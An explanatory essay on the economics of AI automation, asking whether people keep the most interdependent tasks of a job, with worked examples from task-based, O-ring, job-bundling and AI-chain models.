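# Will people keep the most interdependent tasks as AI automates the work around them?

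## The question and the economic ideas behind it

Automation usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest to people, and economists disagree about what then happens to the tasks that people still do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist whose job has five tasks: define a business question, fetch the relevant data, build an analysis, draft a report and present the findings. If AI can do the middle three, the data scientist is left with defining the question and presenting the findings.

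One prediction is entrenchment. The person keeps the first and last tasks, has more time for them, and becomes more valuable for doing them well, since a quick and accurate analysis of the wrong question is worth very little. The other is a cascade. Once AI does the middle tasks, work has to stop at the two human tasks, wait for somebody and be explained, so the employer saves by giving them to AI as well, perhaps even if the person would do them slightly better. Both predictions rest on the interdependence of the five tasks, meaning the degree to which the value or method of one depends on how people or machines do the others. They differ on what interdependence is worth to an employer once most of the surrounding work is cheap.

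### The task-based model

The standard economic account of automation leaves much of this interdependence out. It describes production as a set of tasks and asks, for each one, whether a person or a machine does it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave the approach its influence. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their model of output is

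Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R and L_N are the amounts of labor in routine and nonroutine tasks, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. Computers and people are perfect substitutes inside the bracket. As computers get cheaper, the pay for routine work falls with their price, and workers move toward nonroutine work, which is worth more because there is now more routine output to go with it.

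The three economists tested this on US data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more nonroutine work, especially in the industries that computerized fastest. The model could explain about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check. Machines now do both, so the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has moved, but the model works the same way wherever that boundary is.

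Later versions drop the fixed categories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, focus on how tasks are divided between capital and labor. Automation moves tasks to machines and always lowers labor's share of income, while new tasks in which people have an advantage raise it. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, illustrate the framework with a smartphone, whose production runs from chip making and assembly to inventory, marketing and retail. Assembly alone could be done by craft workers, low-skill workers, people using computerized equipment, or robots. The model fits the data well when applied to 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by about 12 percent.

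Comparative advantage determines who gets which task. It means being better at a task relative to the other ways one could use the time. Suppose an analyst is ten times as fast as an AI system at framing a question but only one and a half times as fast at drafting a report. The analyst is better at both, but an hour spent drafting is an hour not spent framing, so if there is enough framing to do, the AI system should do the drafting. Current economic models of AI use the same logic with more detailed costs. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an organization compares the cost of a person and of an AI system after adding a charge for risk, which on the AI side covers unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. Without further constraints, the organization gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper.

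The equation above includes a form of complementarity, a relation in which doing one task better raises the value of doing another well. But the assignment of tasks is separable in these models. An employer can settle each task by itself, because giving the data fetch to a machine changes neither the cost of the analysis nor the way anyone does it. Tasks have no order in such a model, and passing unfinished work from one worker to the next (a hand-off) costs nothing.

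### Exposure scores

Exposure scores, the figures behind most public claims about AI and jobs, rely on the same simplification. They rate whether AI could speed up or perform a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these scores. It used about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model would cut the time for each task by at least half at equal quality. In the main measure, a task counts in full if a chatbot alone would save that much time, and as half if additional software would be needed. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with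 at least half.

Policy studies still rely on these 2023 ratings, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Exposure Scores*, although the models the raters had in mind are long out of date. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven recent models rate the O\*NET tasks again. They found that the number of exposed workers depends mainly on how much weight to give tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. No data can settle that choice. They also warn against reading an occupation's score as the share of it that AI will automate.

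Even with better ratings, the average would leave out how tasks connect. Take an invented job of ten one-hour tasks, nine of them exposed, which scores 90 percent. Strictly, this means only that AI could at least halve the time for nine tasks, which would bring ten hours down to five and a half or less. Suppose instead that AI does all nine outright. One person can then do what ten did only if the tenth task still takes an hour for somebody who did none of the others, and if the nine outputs are usable as they come. If the person needs twenty minutes to check each output, four hours of human work remain. If stopping for the person costs the employer more than the tenth task adds, the employer may rearrange the work so that nobody does that task, and no hours remain. The job scores 90 percent in all of these cases, because the average depends only on how many tasks AI could speed up.

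Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks may be precursors of others, and that if a list of tasks misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) objects that the 2023 measure implicitly treats every task as one that AI can complete independently. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), two occupations with the same average exposure may fare differently if exposed tasks form a chain in one of them, or if one task is a bottleneck that limits total output however well the rest are done. An exposure score also cannot distinguish between two kinds of work that Autor (2026) contrasts in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. In ride-hailing, technology removed the expertise and left the labor, while in accounting it removed supporting tasks and left the expertise.

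### Kremer's O-ring function

Development economics provided a better starting point for interdependent work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a production function after the one part, among thousands, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each of n tasks has a quality q between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's mistakes in that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product completely or a guaranteed loss of 5 percent of its value. Leaving capital aside, output is proportional to the qualities multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

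Multiplying, where the exposure score averages, changes what one task is worth. Here is the effect of raising a tenth task from 0.80 to 0.90, with the other nine first at 0.90 and then at 0.99:

- Nine tasks at 0.90: output goes from 0.31 to 0.35, a gain of 0.04.
- Nine tasks at 0.99: output goes from 0.73 to 0.82, a gain of 0.09.

The same improvement is worth more than twice as much when the surrounding work is good. Kremer used this effect to explain why firms match skilled workers together, and why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. He also assumed that employers cannot substitute quantity for quality. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef.

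Applied to automation, the arithmetic gives some support to both predictions. If AI raises nine tasks to 0.99, a person who does the tenth well becomes more valuable, which is the idea behind the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). But raising the tenth task from 0.80 to 0.90 produces the same gain if a machine replaces the person. The outcome depends on whether a person or a machine can do the tenth task better, which the function doesn't determine.

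In Kremer's variant for work done in stages, the most reliable worker belongs at the end, because a mistake there spoils all the earlier work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. By this reasoning, a data scientist's employer should care more about who presents the findings than about who fetches the data. However, the model makes the simplifying assumptions that workers make mistakes independently and that fitting their work together takes no time.

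### Interdependence and the cost of coordination

Organization theorists had already studied that missing cost. In 1967 James Thompson distinguished three forms of interdependence by the coordination each requires, and *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applies his scheme to present-day workflows. Interdependence is pooled when people contribute separately to a common result, as when several auditors each examine a different computer system and somebody merges their lists of faults. Common rules are enough to coordinate them. Interdependence is sequential when one person's output is the next person's input, as when a help desk passes a customer's problem up to a specialist, and this takes planning and scheduling. It is reciprocal when each party's work affects the others', as when departments share one budget and whatever one gets changes what the others can have. This needs continual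 mutual adjustment, the most costly form of coordination.

Reciprocal work seems to be the minority, though it occurs at important points. Ju classified 65 business workflows and judged that 48 could run correctly with no more coordination than keeping tasks in order. The other 17 all involved dividing something limited, such as money, staff or capacity. These labels depend on how one splits up the work. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, three moved to the other group. The data scientist's job could easily move too, because it is sequential on paper but becomes reciprocal if an odd result in the analysis sends the data scientist back to rewrite the business question.

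Coordination cost is the time it takes to fit together work by different people or machines, and the errors made in doing so. Ronald Coase made such costs central to the theory of the firm in 1937. He argued that a firm exists where organizing work internally is cheaper than finding a supplier for each piece, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made a similar argument about the workplace in 1992. Specialization makes each worker more productive, but more specialists need more coordination, and the cost of coordinating them limits how finely it is worth dividing labor.

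Demirer and colleagues use this reasoning to explain where one job ends and another begins. An employer who puts more tasks into one job bundle (the set of tasks assigned to one worker) must pay for a worker with all the skills they require. Splitting the bundle lowers that cost but adds a hand-off at every new boundary. An AI system that can do several neighboring tasks changes this trade-off because it needs no hand-offs between them, whereas a person doing a task in the middle of the run creates one on each side. Entrenchment and cascade differ mainly on how much the employer loses at those hand-offs compared with what the person adds.

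It also matters whether a person checks AI's output. With AI assistance, a person uses AI for a task and checks the result before the work moves on, a step called verification. With full automation, AI does the task and its output goes straight into the next one without a human check. If a data scientist asks for a finished report and reads only the report, the drafting is assisted, but the data fetching and analysis behind it are fully automated. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left the distinction out of their exposure ratings, so a high score is compatible with either assistance or full automation.

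### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Formal models can show when an employer would keep the person or drop the task, but not how often those conditions occur. Historical cases are more useful for judging frequency, because some ran to completion over decades and left records of which tasks people kept. But the older machines had narrow uses and could not take on a neighboring task on request.

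Records of current AI use, matched to the order of tasks in a workflow, can show whether AI already does several consecutive tasks. O\*NET does not record that order, so researchers have to find or reconstruct it. Field experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect because they compare workers who get the technology with similar workers who do not. But most are short and leave job boundaries unchanged, while both predictions are largely about what happens after employers change those boundaries. Autor said in March 2026 that "we know almost nothing about this so far."

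Employment and pay records cover far more people and will eventually reflect such changes to jobs, but only after a delay, and they don't show which task within a job was reassigned. Banerjee and colleagues treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. An occupation can be far along in one stage and have barely started the next, so a fall in hiring is weak evidence of a cascade unless something else shows that AI took over the tasks.

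## Models in which the remaining human tasks gain value

The main formal argument for entrenchment comes from *O-Ring Automation*, which Gans and Goldfarb published as a working paper in January 2026. The paper starts from Kremer's function, in which the qualities of a product's tasks multiply, and adds a fixed number of hours that a worker divides among the tasks in the job. A task that gets more hours turns out better. The employer can also rent a machine for any task, which it does at a fixed quality. The worker then spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

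### A three-task illustration

An invented job with three tasks, simpler than anything in the paper, shows the arithmetic. When a person does a task, its quality equals the share of the day they spend on it, so a third of a day gives a quality of 1/3 and a whole day gives perfect work. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality q and, for now, costs nothing.

| Tasks given to machines | Share of the day for each human task | Output |
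|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |
| One | 1/2 | q × 1/2 × 1/2 = q/4 |
| Two | 1 | q × q × 1 = q² |
| Three | no human tasks | q × q × q = q³ |

The first machine is worth using if q/4 is more than 1/27, or q is above about 0.15. The person was doing that task at 0.33, but the employer can gain even from a machine less than half as good because the person's other two tasks go from 0.33 to 0.50. The second machine is worth using only if q is above 1/4, and the third only if q is above 1, which is impossible because 1 is perfect quality. The required quality rises each time because the person has more time for the next task.

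The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If a job has n tasks and machines take k of them, output rises when

q > (a/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

where a is the quality a person reaches by spending the whole day on one task (1 in the illustration). The first factor, a/n, is the person's quality on each task before automation. The second is below 1 as long as the person keeps at least one task. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, puts this in words: a machine as good as the person was always raises output, and a somewhat worse one can too.

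One of three results Gans and Goldfarb draw from the mechanism is that employers cannot sensibly judge tasks one at a time, since automating one changes the return on automating the others. In the illustration, a machine of quality 0.2 would do any of the three identical tasks equally well, yet the employer should give it one and keep the person on the other two. An exposure score would rate all three tasks the same. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, scores built by averaging will overstate how many people lose their work.

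Employers also adopt machines several at a time, though in the illustration this happens only if machines cost something. If renting one costs 0.1, where 1 is the value of a perfect product, and q is 0.5, one machine raises output from 0.037 to 0.125, a gain smaller than its rent. Two machines raise output to 0.25, which covers both rents and leaves slightly more than the employer had without them. If q improves gradually, the employer uses no machines until q reaches about 0.49 and then installs two at once. A long period without visible change is therefore weak evidence that a job is safe.

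Third, labor income can rise under partial automation, because good machine work multiplies the value of the tasks that people still do. With two machines at 0.9, output in the illustration is 0.81, and all of it depends on the person doing the last task. Without machines, the same person produced 0.037. The increase is this large because of the harsh assumption that a third of a day produces poor work, but its direction doesn't depend on that assumption.

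### Time, demand and better machines

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the mechanism to a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy, and the client gets a better service. Gans also describes a less favorable outcome, in which there is less legal work and the firm needs fewer lawyers.

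Part of the difference is whether extra time improves the remaining work. It probably does for legal strategy or a difficult negotiation, but it does very little for approving expense claims. If the person in the illustration could do perfect work in half a day, two machines would leave them idle for the other half. The employer would then give them more cases or employ fewer people.

Which of these happens depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Imas imagines a firm where ten workers each make one calculator a day, until automation lets each of them make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker. If they buy far more at the lower price, it hires. Suppose that automating nine tenths of a job lets each person serve ten times as many customers, and that the price falls to a tenth. Employment then grows if the price elasticity is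 above 1, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by more than 1 percent, and shrinks if it is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise about 3.2 times and the firm needs about a third of its workers, so most lose their jobs even though people still do the last task. At 1.5, sales rise about 32 times and employment roughly triples. Economists often cite bank tellers after the arrival of cash machines as a case of expanding demand.

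The other weakness is the assumption that a fully focused person beats the machine. This is true in the illustration because it treats a whole day of human work as perfect. If a whole day gets the person only to 0.8, the three bars fall to about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.80, and a machine at 0.85 should take over the last task too. The focus mechanism raises the standard that the last machine has to meet but doesn't prevent a machine from meeting it, and machines keep improving while a person's day stays the same length.

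An employer might automate the last task even sooner, because the illustration also leaves out the person's pay. Suppose two machines each perform at 0.9, a person does the last task perfectly, and the wage is 0.2. Output is 0.81. Replacing the person with a third machine at 0.76 would cut output to about 0.62, but the employer would save the whole wage and come out slightly ahead. Counting the wage therefore lowers the quality a machine needs on the last task from 1 to about 0.75. The employer saves the wage only once that last machine is in place, because the person is needed until then.

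This makes the person's pay hard to predict as the machine approaches the bar. Gans notes that the worker's contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative to the worker improves. Luis Garicano, in *A New Year's letter to a young person*, expects people with simple jobs to become more productive and richer "until their work is worth nothing." His example is a junior customer support agent, whom AI makes steadily more effective until it can handle the calls alone.

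### Weak and strong bundles

In the O-ring model, an employer who automates a task pays only the machine's rent. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) adds the cost of separating that task from the rest of the job. In its two-task model, AI can either assist a person with one task or do that task autonomously while the person does the other. If the cost of separation is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over its task, leaving the person with a narrower job. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the person's work, but the person still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

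Splitting a job can hurt the people who keep the remaining part of it. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026), a report for human resources managers, explains Garicano and colleagues' finding that productivity rises most when employers break jobs apart. The workers who used to do the whole job all move into the remaining task, and the extra supply lowers the pay for it. This seems to contradict the O-ring result mostly because Gans and Goldfarb follow one worker whose time goes into a better product, while Garicano and colleagues count all the workers who now have time to spare. A data scientist freed from fetching data can frame more business questions, but so can every other data scientist, so the going rate falls unless employers want many more questions framed.

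The value of the remaining tasks also depends on which part AI takes. *May Your Job Be Messy*, by the journalist Peter Coy, describes the bad case, in which AI takes the tasks that needed expertise and leaves a "shell" that many more people can do. Travel agents seem to have fared better, because their remaining task gained value even though most of the jobs disappeared. Garicano's *The task is not the job* uses them as an example of a weak bundle, because online booking easily separated the search for flights and hotels from the agent. Employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive, personalized trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, though some of that rise may only mean that the lowest-paid agents left.

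### What holds a bundle together

The same three economists extended the argument in their June 2026 book, *Messy Jobs*. They apply Coase's question about the firm to a single job, asking why one person diagnoses the patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family. Their answer is again coordination cost. As Owens reports it, the test is whether removing one task stops the rest of the job from working, which can happen for several reasons.

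Liability is the clearest example. An accountant signs an audit that a bank and the securities regulator will rely on, and carries the legal risk if it is wrong. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent. About a decade later the United States had 1.6 million of them. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow 5 percent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who record transactions but do not sign for them, falls 6 percent. These projections are consistent with the theory but do not test it.

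If AI drafts a document, a person edits it and the result is bad, it may be impossible to tell whether the draft or the editing was at fault. Employers who cannot measure two contributions separately have trouble paying for them separately or assigning blame, so it is simpler to make one person responsible for the whole.

With knowledge spillovers, doing one task makes a person better at another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient and going through the clinical record. A small 2013 study found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time looking at scans. Shared context works in much the same way. A bank manager who looks after small-business clients researches a client's finances and then meets the client. AI can do the research well, but the manager needs to have absorbed it to have a useful conversation, so a file prepared by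 someone else is a poor substitute for doing the research.

Other tasks belong together because someone has to synchronize them, or because nobody knows in advance which will come up. Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying outright and to prevent exchanges that could end up on social media. Since a routine call can turn delicate halfway through, separating routine from delicate work would require constant switching between the AI and human agents, which a senior manager thought would take too much coordination.

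As AI improves, some of these ties would protect human work better than others. Spillovers and shared context are reasons to give all the tasks to one performer, but that performer need not be human. An AI system that has read the clinical record and a transcript of the conversation with the patient might read the scan better for the same reason the radiologist does. The person keeps the tasks only if at least one of them is something AI cannot do or nobody will let it do. Similarly, the switching cost in Hangzhou would disappear if the AI model could handle the delicate calls.

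Tasks that depend on liability and authority seem more likely to stay with people, though for institutional reasons. Managers settle disputes that no contract covers, such as who gets access to a wall when the electrician and the plumber both need it on the same day, and others accept the decision partly because the manager can be blamed for it. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire this authority. It would need equivalents of company registries, professional licensing and courts, which took centuries to build for people. Until then a person has to hold the authority, but this protects far fewer people than now work with the information behind those decisions.

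As Coy reports Garicano's argument, mess protects a job only when the work is also cognitively difficult. A store greeter or receptionist deals with unpredictable visitors all day, but a kiosk may still take over the job because the thinking involved is simple. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk in a Princeton seminar series, also describes a threat to strong bundles. In that account, unbundling is a greater danger to workers than automation itself, and falling coordination costs would leave shells of jobs behind.

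Employers have good reason to look for ways to unbundle jobs. As Owens recounts, Garicano and Paul Heaton studied what happened when American police forces began mapping crime by computer in the 1990s and 2000s. Forces that bought the computers but changed nothing else did not reduce crime or solve more cases. Only forces that also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders accountable for results saw gains. If AI works similarly, keeping every job as it is will be unprofitable.

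We still rely mostly on judgment to say how many of today's bundles are strong. According to the summary of the talk, good research on which bundles will survive is lacking. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026) found little direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects.

### When protecting one job removes another

One worker's tasks can stay bundled together while another worker loses their job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) models a labor market in which tasks require different levels of expertise and employers choose how to divide them into jobs. The most expert task in a job sets its wage. Adding easier tasks to the job therefore means paying an expert's wage for them, but giving them to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the first worker did. Employers set job boundaries where these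 two losses balance.

Automating a task can split a job or widen it. The job splits if the machine has standardized interfaces, so that anyone can pick up its output. A job in the middle of the expertise ranking tends to widen if running the machine requires context that the jobholder already has. AI can also change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by making it easier to pick up where someone else left off.

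Gans shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Suppose a junior lawyer reviews documents for a senior lawyer, and a professional rule requires whoever signs to have supervised the review. When AI takes over the reviewing, the rule keeps supervision in the senior lawyer's job. The senior lawyer is as secure as before, but the firm no longer needs the junior. Someone who looked only at the senior job would see the entrenchment but miss the loss of the junior one.

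The loss may eventually reach the senior job too. Coy relays Garicano's point that junior employees have always done low-value work in exchange for training. Once AI does that work for almost nothing, juniors have nothing to exchange for training, and it is unclear where future senior lawyers will learn the judgment that made their job a strong bundle.

Workers who keep a redrawn job may also be paid for a different skill. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans emphasized that a skill with no effect on pay before AI can become the main source of pay afterwards, while the skill that used to set the wage no longer affects it. In his hospital example, AI starts to read images, and the radiologist either takes on overseeing the AI model or only consults with physicians while a specialist oversees it. Studies that hold job boundaries fixed can miss such changes and even get the direction of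 AI's effect on wages wrong.

### The number of tasks in a job

Imas adds a reason to expect jobs with few tasks to be automated first. Installing AI in an existing organization costs money, and the employer recovers far more of it by removing a whole job than by removing part of one. Imas uses an investment of $10 million to automate one task. Suppose 100 workers do that task and earn $100,000 each. If it is one of twenty equal tasks, automating it frees 5 percent of their time, worth $500,000 a year, and the investment takes twenty years to pay back. If it is the only task left, the employer saves the full $10 million every year. The $500,000 figure is somewhat too low if the freed time also improves the other nineteen tasks, but it would still be far below $10 million.

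Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher AI exposure scores. Roughly three million Americans work as truck drivers, and on long-haul routes the job is mostly driving, since other people load the truck and plan the logistics. Consultants do research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, among other tasks, so a client still needs the consultant if AI does two of these. Garicano agrees about trucking, which he calls close to a single-task "clean" job, the opposite of a messy one. He thinks regulation is the main protection such jobs have.

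*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how a job's chance of full automation depends on its number of core tasks. If those tasks are drawn independently at random from the full range of tasks, the chance that machines can do all of them is the share of tasks machines can do, raised to the power of the number of core tasks. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the chance is 90 percent for a job with one core task, 48 percent for a job with seven, and 12 percent for a job with twenty.

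However, assuming that AI becomes able to do each task independently of the others is probably too optimistic. A consultant's research, data analysis and slides draw on similar abilities, so an AI system that can do one can probably do the others. Having seven tasks may therefore protect the job little better than having two or three.

The number of tasks in a job also doesn't stay fixed. After AI has taken nineteen of twenty, the job has one task left, and the incentive that protected that task now favors automating it. A reader who commented on Imas's essay described the consequence for white-collar workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." In the payroll example, if the employer still has its 100 workers by then, the investment that would have taken twenty years to pay back on the first task takes one year on the last.

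## Models in which automating one task pulls in the next

People can also lose a task that they do better than AI, because the work would have to stop for them to do it. Gans and Goldfarb's model leaves this out, since its tasks have no order and a machine's output arrives ready to use. Demirer and colleagues instead model work as a fixed sequence of tasks (which they call steps), where a person has to check what AI produces before anyone else can build on it.

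### What a chain costs

An employer can have a task done by hand, with AI assistance or by full automation. Doing it by hand takes a fixed amount of human time. With assistance, a person spends time c on each attempt, writing the request and checking the result, and tries again until the AI system succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected time is c/q, or 2c when q is 0.5. Full automation takes no human time, but a task can be fully automated only within an AI chain, because a person still has to check the chain's last output.

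The expected human time for a chain of n tasks is

c_last / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c_last is the time to check the final output once. The run succeeds only if every task in it succeeds, and the person repeats the whole run until that happens, so 1 divided by the product is the average number of runs.

Each run of the chain thus needs only one check, however many tasks the chain contains. Suppose AI draws a chart with a success rate of 0.9 and a person needs 4 minutes to check it. Because failed runs must be repeated, the expected checking time is 4.4 minutes. Adding an earlier task with a success rate of 0.95 raises this to 4.7 minutes, only because more runs fail. The increase is the same however long the earlier task would take to do or check separately.

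A person who does a task in the middle of a run of AI work splits the run in two, and the AI work before and after that task must be checked separately. One drawback of keeping the person is therefore an extra check.

### How AI gets a task that people do better

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks, which they leave unnamed. Here they are as part of a data scientist's work, with the paper's numbers read as minutes:

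| Task | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the data | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Excluding bad records | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Drawing the chart | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each task is assigned separately, the person should do the cleaning and exclusions and AI should make the chart, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The person rejects about three charts before getting a good one, but each rejection takes only 4 minutes. The employer therefore saves time by including the exclusions in the chain, even though the person could do them alone in about half the time they would take with AI.

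The savings come almost entirely from the data cleaning. Chaining only the exclusions and the chart would take 14.8 minutes, while doing the exclusions by hand and the chart with AI takes 10.4. Adding the cleaning to that chain adds less than a minute and saves 25. AI does the exclusions because the cleaned data must pass through them to reach the final check.

This depends heavily on how long it takes to check cleaned data. If a person could do that in under 5 minutes instead of 25, AI could clean the data, the person could check them and do the exclusions, and the chain would no longer be faster. The position of the exclusions matters as much. If the person could settle them before the cleaning, they would take 6 minutes by hand and a chain of the other two tasks would take 4.7, for a total of 10.7 minutes. That is less than any arrangement with the exclusions in the middle.

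The paper's Proposition 1 generalizes the example in two ways. First, however large a person's advantage on a task, there is a range of conditions in the neighboring tasks under which the cheapest arrangement gives the task to AI. The same task can therefore be done by a person in one firm and by AI in another. Second, if AI does the task at some set of success rates, it still does so when the success rate rises for that task or any of its neighbors.

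Demirer and colleagues point out that the proposition is local. It compares ways of arranging a task and its two neighbors while the rest of the workflow stays fixed, so it does not establish that AI would do the task in the cheapest arrangement of the whole sequence. To find that arrangement, the employer has to work through the sequence from the start. The cheapest way to complete the first k tasks is either to complete the first k − 1 as cheaply as possible and then do task k by hand, or to use a chain that begins at the best earlier point and ends at task k. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of tasks, so an employer with good estimates could do this.

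### The same tasks in a different order

How much AI an employer uses depends on how the tasks suited to AI are spread through the work. Demirer and colleagues show this with two hard tasks and two easy ones. The hard tasks use the same numbers as the exclusions above. The easy ones take 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. So even on these tasks, AI assistance is slightly slower than working by hand, at 8.6 minutes.

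If easy and hard tasks alternate, chaining them saves no time, and the person does all four by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy tasks are consecutive, AI can chain them in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 they take by hand, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. AI then does half of the tasks, although only their order has changed and a person would still be faster than AI at each one separately. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

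The paper calls work fragmented when its AI-suited tasks lie far apart. Giving a lecture is less fragmented than tutoring, because background research, slides and examples fall in a block of preparation that AI can do in one run. A tutor does similar tasks, but they are interspersed with diagnosing what a student has misunderstood and responding to it. This protects the tutor only while AI is bad at diagnosing and responding. Once AI can do those as well, the whole session can become one chain.

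To measure fragmentation, Demirer and colleagues imagine someone who can foresee which tasks AI would get right on the first attempt. This person puts each unbroken run of successes under a single check (unless doing the run by hand is quicker) and does the remaining tasks one at a time in the cheaper way. The expected cost of doing so is the fragmentation index. If every check takes the same time, and no task takes less than that by hand, the order of tasks enters the index only through

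− (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ)

so the index falls when reliable tasks are neighbors. Take four tasks that each take a person as long as two checks, with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. In that order the index is 4.3 checks, and if the 0.9s and 0.3s alternate it is 4.6. The cheapest arrangements actually cost 5.2 and 6.1, so the index ranks the two orders correctly but understates the difference. In general, the true cost can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times the index, which is too wide a range to rank similar workflows with confidence. The index is more useful for explaining why two jobs with equal exposure could use AI very differently, a pattern Demirer and colleagues also look for in records of current AI use.

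### Why the gains come in jumps

As AI improves, the cheapest arrangement stays the same for a while and then changes all at once. Demirer and colleagues show this using only the exclusions and the chart, as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate on the chart equals its quality, and its success rate on the exclusions equals its quality raised to the eleventh power, so at a quality of 0.9 the rates are 0.9 and about 0.3, as before.

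Up to an AI quality of 0.5, the person does both tasks by hand in 14 minutes, so better AI saves no time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the person uses AI only for the chart. Above 0.92, AI does both tasks in a chain. Raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves more than 6 minutes, because above 0.92 each improvement applies to both tasks.

In this example the exclusions go straight from human work to full automation, with no assisted stage. At the switch, AI gets them right only about 42 percent of the time, and it would need about 58 percent to beat the person on that task alone. A worker who expected to keep the exclusions until AI became better at them would lose them sooner, possibly without ever having used AI for them.

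Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) finds a similar jump for a different reason. If doing one task makes a person better at related ones, people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice helps them with the tasks the machine can't do. Automating the first few related tasks therefore adds little or no output, while automating the rest adds more because nobody needs the practice anymore. Under both models, firms could report small gains from AI for years and then reorganize quickly.

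### Hand-offs, skill and the boundaries of jobs

So far, one worker has done the whole sequence at a fixed wage. Over a longer period, the employer can also decide how many people to divide it among and what skills to pay for. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's hourly pay is proportional to the total skill the job requires, so a job costs its total skill multiplied by its total time. The employer can then compare the cost of skills that go unused during parts of a broad job with the cost of hand-offs between narrower jobs. For example, paying a professor to wipe a whiteboard is expensive, but finding and instructing somebody else mid-lecture would cost more.

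In their example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. If hand-offs are free, the cheapest design is three separate jobs, at a total cost of 9. If a hand-off instead takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second, three separate jobs cost 18.5. Combining the first two tasks into one job lowers the total to 18, so the employer combines them.

AI can move this boundary in either direction. Suppose AI takes over the first task, and checking it requires a skill of only 1. If the check still takes an hour, the hand-off involves a cheaper worker than before, and three separate jobs cost less again (10.5 against 11). If the check takes a quarter of an hour, so little skill goes unused in the combined job that combining costs less again (9.5 against 9.75). AI may also shorten the hand-offs themselves, for example by writing the summary for the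 next worker, which favors narrower jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

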